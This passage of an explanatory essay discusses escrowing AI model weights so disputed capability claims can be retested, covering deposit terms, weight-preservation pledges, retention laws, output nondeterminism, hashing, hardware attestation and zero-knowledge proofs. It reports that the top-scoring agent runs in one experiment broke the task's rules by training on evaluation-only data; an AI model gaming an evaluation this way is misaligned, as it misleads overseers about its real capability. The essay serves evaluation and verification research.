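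Larkfield would therefore have to deposit the scaffold, the tools and a complete copy of the software environment as well as the weights. It would also have to record every setting, including those it left at their defaults. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not set a reasoning level for their agents, so the service applied its default, which for two of the models was the highest level. Recording only "default" would be useless once the service had changed or closed. The deposit should also include the 200 tasks, the scoring program and the logs of the original runs.

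The holder needs computers that can run the model, security as good as the developer's, and no stake in the result. When it receives the deposit, it should repeat part of the original test. This would reveal missing files while Larkfield could still supply them, and give the holder its own baseline for later comparisons.

The hardest term to agree on is who can demand a test. If Larkfield could refuse, it would block any test it expected to fail. If anyone could demand one, competitors might request tests to study the model. The agreement could limit requests to customers, regulators, courts and journals that had published the result, and require a fee that the holder refunds if the capability claim fails. The holder's staff would run the tasks on its own machines. The agreement should also remain in force if Larkfield is sold or goes bankrupt, and say when the holder must delete its copy.

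### Why storage by the developer is not escrow

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that the company puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

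Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the pledge went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that practical ways to preserve access to old models were still missing. Access is the main difference between storage and escrow. Anthropic names no outside holder and gives nobody a right to test a stored model, so Anthropic decides whether anyone can check its disputed claims. The pledge also lapses if the company closes.

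It also covers less than a tester would need. The weights of Claude Fable 5 alone would not recreate the version evaluators used in June 2026 or the one they used in July, because the two had different safety filters. A research model that Anthropic used for a few proofs and never released might not count as in "significant internal use".

*Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company could delete a retired model without anyone knowing. It suggests that the company register a hash of the file when archiving it, then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. The proof would reveal nothing about the weights. Methods of this kind usually check randomly chosen pieces of the file. If the company had lost 1% of the pieces, checking 300 would reveal the loss about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

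According to the post, a company could still register a file full of zeros and keep that. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the model. If nobody had done so, an auditor could later compare the stored model's answers with ones that users had saved. Even with perfect proof that it kept the file, the company could refuse to let anyone test the model, but the proof would be a useful addition to an agreement that gives outsiders the right to test it.

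### What the law makes developers keep

Recent laws on advanced AI require developers to keep documents. The main provisions on how long they must keep them do not cover weights.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | The full text behind any redactions in its published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Tests and results, in enough detail for others to repeat the testing | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
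| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The full text behind any redactions | 5 years |
| EU Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Documentation of the model, including earlier versions | At least 10 years |

The test records required by the original New York law would have been the most useful of these to someone checking a withdrawn system. The duty to keep them appears in an earlier bill from the New York State Senate, and the National Law Review reports that the law as signed still contained it. The Senate's amending bill then replaced that text with a version that omits the duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York dropped the requirement before any developer had to follow it.

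California's law, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers can meet this requirement and still delete the weights.

The EU code applies to the companies that sign it. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version* says the code's documentation covers a model's architecture, size, training process and intended uses. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It might show that Larkfield had replaced Mason's model with a smaller one under the same name, but it would not show whether Mason completed 70% of its tasks.

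Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois act, so an audit would cover a capability claim only if the claim mattered for compliance.

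### A dispute two years after retirement

Two years after Larkfield retires Mason, a former customer sues, arguing that Mason never completed more than half of such tasks. A court orders a test, and the escrow holder starts the saved system. The weights are identical to the ones Larkfield deposited, but much of what Mason worked with has changed.

| Part of the original test | What may have changed | What the holder can do |
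| --- | --- | --- |
| Software packages that Mason downloaded | New versions, or none | Use copies saved with the deposit |
| Websites that Mason consulted | Pages have disappeared, or now contain the solutions | Use saved copies and block the live web |
| Another company's search engine or model | The company has replaced or closed it | Replay saved replies, where Mason asks the same questions |
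| Processors | The original type is no longer available | Run part of the test on old and new processors while both exist |

The third problem is the hardest to solve. Mason will probably word some of its searches differently this time, and there will be no saved replies for those searches. The holder may have to drop the tasks that depend on such services. It should choose which tasks to drop before seeing any new results, so that it can't choose them because they hurt one side.

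Suppose it excludes 40 tasks. Mason originally completed 112 of the remaining 160, which is still 70%. If it now completes 104 (65%), the 95% interval for the decline runs from about −5 to +15 percentage points, so the result is consistent with Larkfield's claim. If it completes only 80 (50%), the interval is roughly 10 to 30 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation. These intervals are slightly too wide because they treat the two runs as separate samples, although both used the same tasks.

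A drop of 20 points could mean that Larkfield gave Mason unreported help, that it published the best of several runs, or that the saved environment no longer works properly. The holder's own baseline helps distinguish these explanations. If Mason completed 69% of the tasks when Larkfield made the deposit and 50% now, something has changed since then, and the customer's case is weaker than it looks.

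Escrow has an advantage here over testing Larkfield's current product, which may have been trained on published solutions to the tasks. Mason's weights have not changed since the deposit, so it can't have learned from solutions published later, and the holder only has to stop it from looking them up.

### Why the same input can give a different output

The holder compares success rates because it can't expect Mason to repeat its old runs word for word. In practice, a language model's output isn't repeatable even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token.

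The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

That order depends on what else the computer is doing. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a service usually processes one person's prompt in a batch with other people's, and may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that this is the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers at temperature zero. The service would produce the same output from exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot control the other requests.

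A tiny difference can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. In Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the service somewhat slower. It also doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different type of processor or with a newer version of the software, which is a problem for anyone rerunning stored weights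 two years later.

Yuan and colleagues measured that effect. They ran small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three correct answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, the accuracy was the same every time. An escrow holder could use 32-bit arithmetic to make its own tests repeatable, but it would then run the model differently from the developer.

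Agents vary more visibly, because an early choice affects every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 programming problems, collecting 60,000 runs. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst of ten identical tests were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not help. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found similar variation in office work, where three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at handling one employee's grievance ended very differently.

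Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in more depth, in which an agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Repeated runs of a typical combination differed more than the averages of the six combinations did. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have required about 39 to 113 runs of each.

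Ten of the 312 runs in that experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules, mostly by training on data meant only for evaluation. If a developer had demonstrated the best run and a holder later reran the agent, the holder would probably have got a lower score even with everything preserved. The holder would need the program from the original run to find out why.

Settling a small disagreement therefore takes many more reruns than settling a large one. Bjarnason and colleagues' method suggests that detecting a two-point difference on their benchmark takes about nine complete runs, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. A single remarkable success is even harder to check. If a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, the holder needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again. That many attempts might be practical for a tax return, but not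 for a proof that took 10,000 agents 88 hours.

### Linking the stored model to the old result

A successful rerun shows that the deposited model can do the task. Larkfield might still have used another model in the original demonstration, perhaps a larger one that it didn't want to deposit. A hash of the weights, attestation by secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can each provide part of the evidence that the original demonstration used the deposited model, but they require very different amounts of resources.

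Hashing needs the fewest resources of these methods. A computer can hash a terabyte of weights in less than an hour. Larkfield publishes the hash of Mason's weights on the day of the demonstration. The holder recalculates it when the deposit arrives, and again before any test. If the hashes match, the holder has the file that Larkfield registered. Readers still have to trust Larkfield's claim that this file produced the results in the demonstration.

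A matching hash also verifies only the files that were hashed. *Safety cases we can check together* makes this point about plans to publish the recommendation engine behind the "For You" feed on X, arguing that the weights alone would not identify which system the company had released. Larkfield should therefore hash the scaffold, settings and software along with the weights.

Attestation can establish what ran, provided that Larkfield uses it during the original test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version for a case in which the developer won't share its weights and the tester won't share its questions. It works as follows:

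1. A computer starts a published program inside an enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of the machine, and the hardware records a hash of the program.
2. The program creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the key and the program's hash with a secret built into the chip.
3. The developer and the tester check the signature. One then sends encrypted weights, and the other sends encrypted questions and scoring code.
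4. The program decrypts both and runs the test.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, questions and code to the score, and the program publishes it in a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with an eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They had to compress it to fit in the enclave, which ran on ordinary processors rented from Amazon.

| | In the enclave, compressed | On a graphics processor, uncompressed |
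| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost of using the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead as low as five times with graphics processors that have their own secure mode. When they wrote, that mode could not combine several processors, which the largest models need.

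The signed score applies to the compressed model, so someone still has to argue that the full model would do at least as well. The system can at least attest that one is a compressed copy of the other.

Everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on several makers' hardware would let each reader choose which maker to trust. But it would also put the weights and questions at more risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

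Attestation shows failed attempts only if every run goes into the log. For an agent such as Mason, it also covers only what happens inside the enclave. If Mason can send messages to a website, a person there could be sending back the answers. The tester would have to block or record such connections.

Customers can also use the method to check which model answered them. Schnabl and colleagues' system can attach a signed statement to each reply with the model's hash and test score. These statements would also reveal honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of a model.

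Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly while keeping part of the input secret. They require trust in mathematics and the software that implements it, rather than in a hardware maker. South, Camuto and colleagues applied them to a range of small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software turns a model into a fixed list of arithmetic steps, then generates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The company runs the model normally and saves the input and output. It can then prove that a model with the published weight hash turns that input into that output. Anyone with the small key can check the proof without seeing the weights.

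| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (one half) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of arithmetic steps, which is why the language model took longer than an image generator with four times as many weights. Each token also needed its own proof. A 500-token answer would have taken 16 days of computing, although many machines could share the work. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single token from the Llama model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave would take almost three years.

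These are early figures, and better software may have greatly reduced the computation needed since 2024. South and colleagues wrote that the limits ruled out the most advanced models at the time. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still described zero-knowledge methods as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

Such proofs are especially useful in a dispute because the company can make them after the run. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge only the outputs they doubt, so the company has to produce a few proofs instead of millions. If Larkfield had published the weight hash and kept the weights and its records of the original run, a court could ask for a proof of one disputed step two years later. For outputs that involved random choices, Larkfield would also need a record of those choices. A failed proof would be hard to interpret, because rounding differences could be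 responsible. A successful one would show that Mason's model could have produced that step from that input. It would not show who wrote the input, and an engineer might have typed the solution into it.

### Theft, secrecy, export law and cost

The strongest argument against escrow is that it creates another copy to steal. A developer can fix a fault in its own security, but it can't recall weights stolen from an escrow holder. *Proof of retention* recommends its own scheme over escrow for this reason, since the weights never leave the developer. Attackers do target outside evaluators, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

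Encryption reduces the risk. Larkfield could deposit an encrypted file and divide the key into three parts, held by Larkfield, the holder and a court, so that any two of them together could open the file. A thief who broke into the holder's computers would get nothing usable, and Larkfield could not block a court-ordered test. The weights would be decrypted only during a test, and an enclave could protect them even then.

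Trade secrets are easier to protect than the weights. The holder can return scores instead of full outputs, and limit the number of questions so that a competitor can't train its own model on the answers. But these limits make the test less informative. Someone investigating why Mason failed would want to read its work, so the court might appoint an expert who sees everything but publishes only conclusions.

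Export law could stop a test. An order like the one that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension could prevent a holder from letting its foreign staff run a deposited model. Keeping the deposit in the developer's country would avoid sending weights abroad, but a European regulator might then have to rely on an American holder to test a product that Europeans had used.

Storage is cheap. *Proof of retention* estimates that keeping one model for 30 years, with spare copies, would cost $10,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Escrow avoids most of this cost because the holder runs a model only when somebody has a right to test it. The holder would still need enough suitable processors and people who remember how to operate ten-year-old software.

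The benefit of escrow depends on which questions remain unanswered when the system is gone. If OpenAI had put o3-preview into escrow, ARC Prize could have run it with as little computing power as the released o3 used, and learned how much of the drop in score between the two versions was due to the reduced computing power. If DeepMind had deposited AlphaZero, outsiders could have searched it for weaknesses like KataGo's, or played it against a newer Stockfish.

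For most products, these benefits probably don't justify a second copy of the weights. A cheaper arrangement would be for the developer to keep the weights, publish a hash of them on the day of the demonstration, prove regularly that it still has the file, and sign a contract letting a named tester run the model on its premises. The developer could still break that contract or go out of business, so full escrow makes more sense for the few claims that courts, regulators or large customers are likely to rely on for years.
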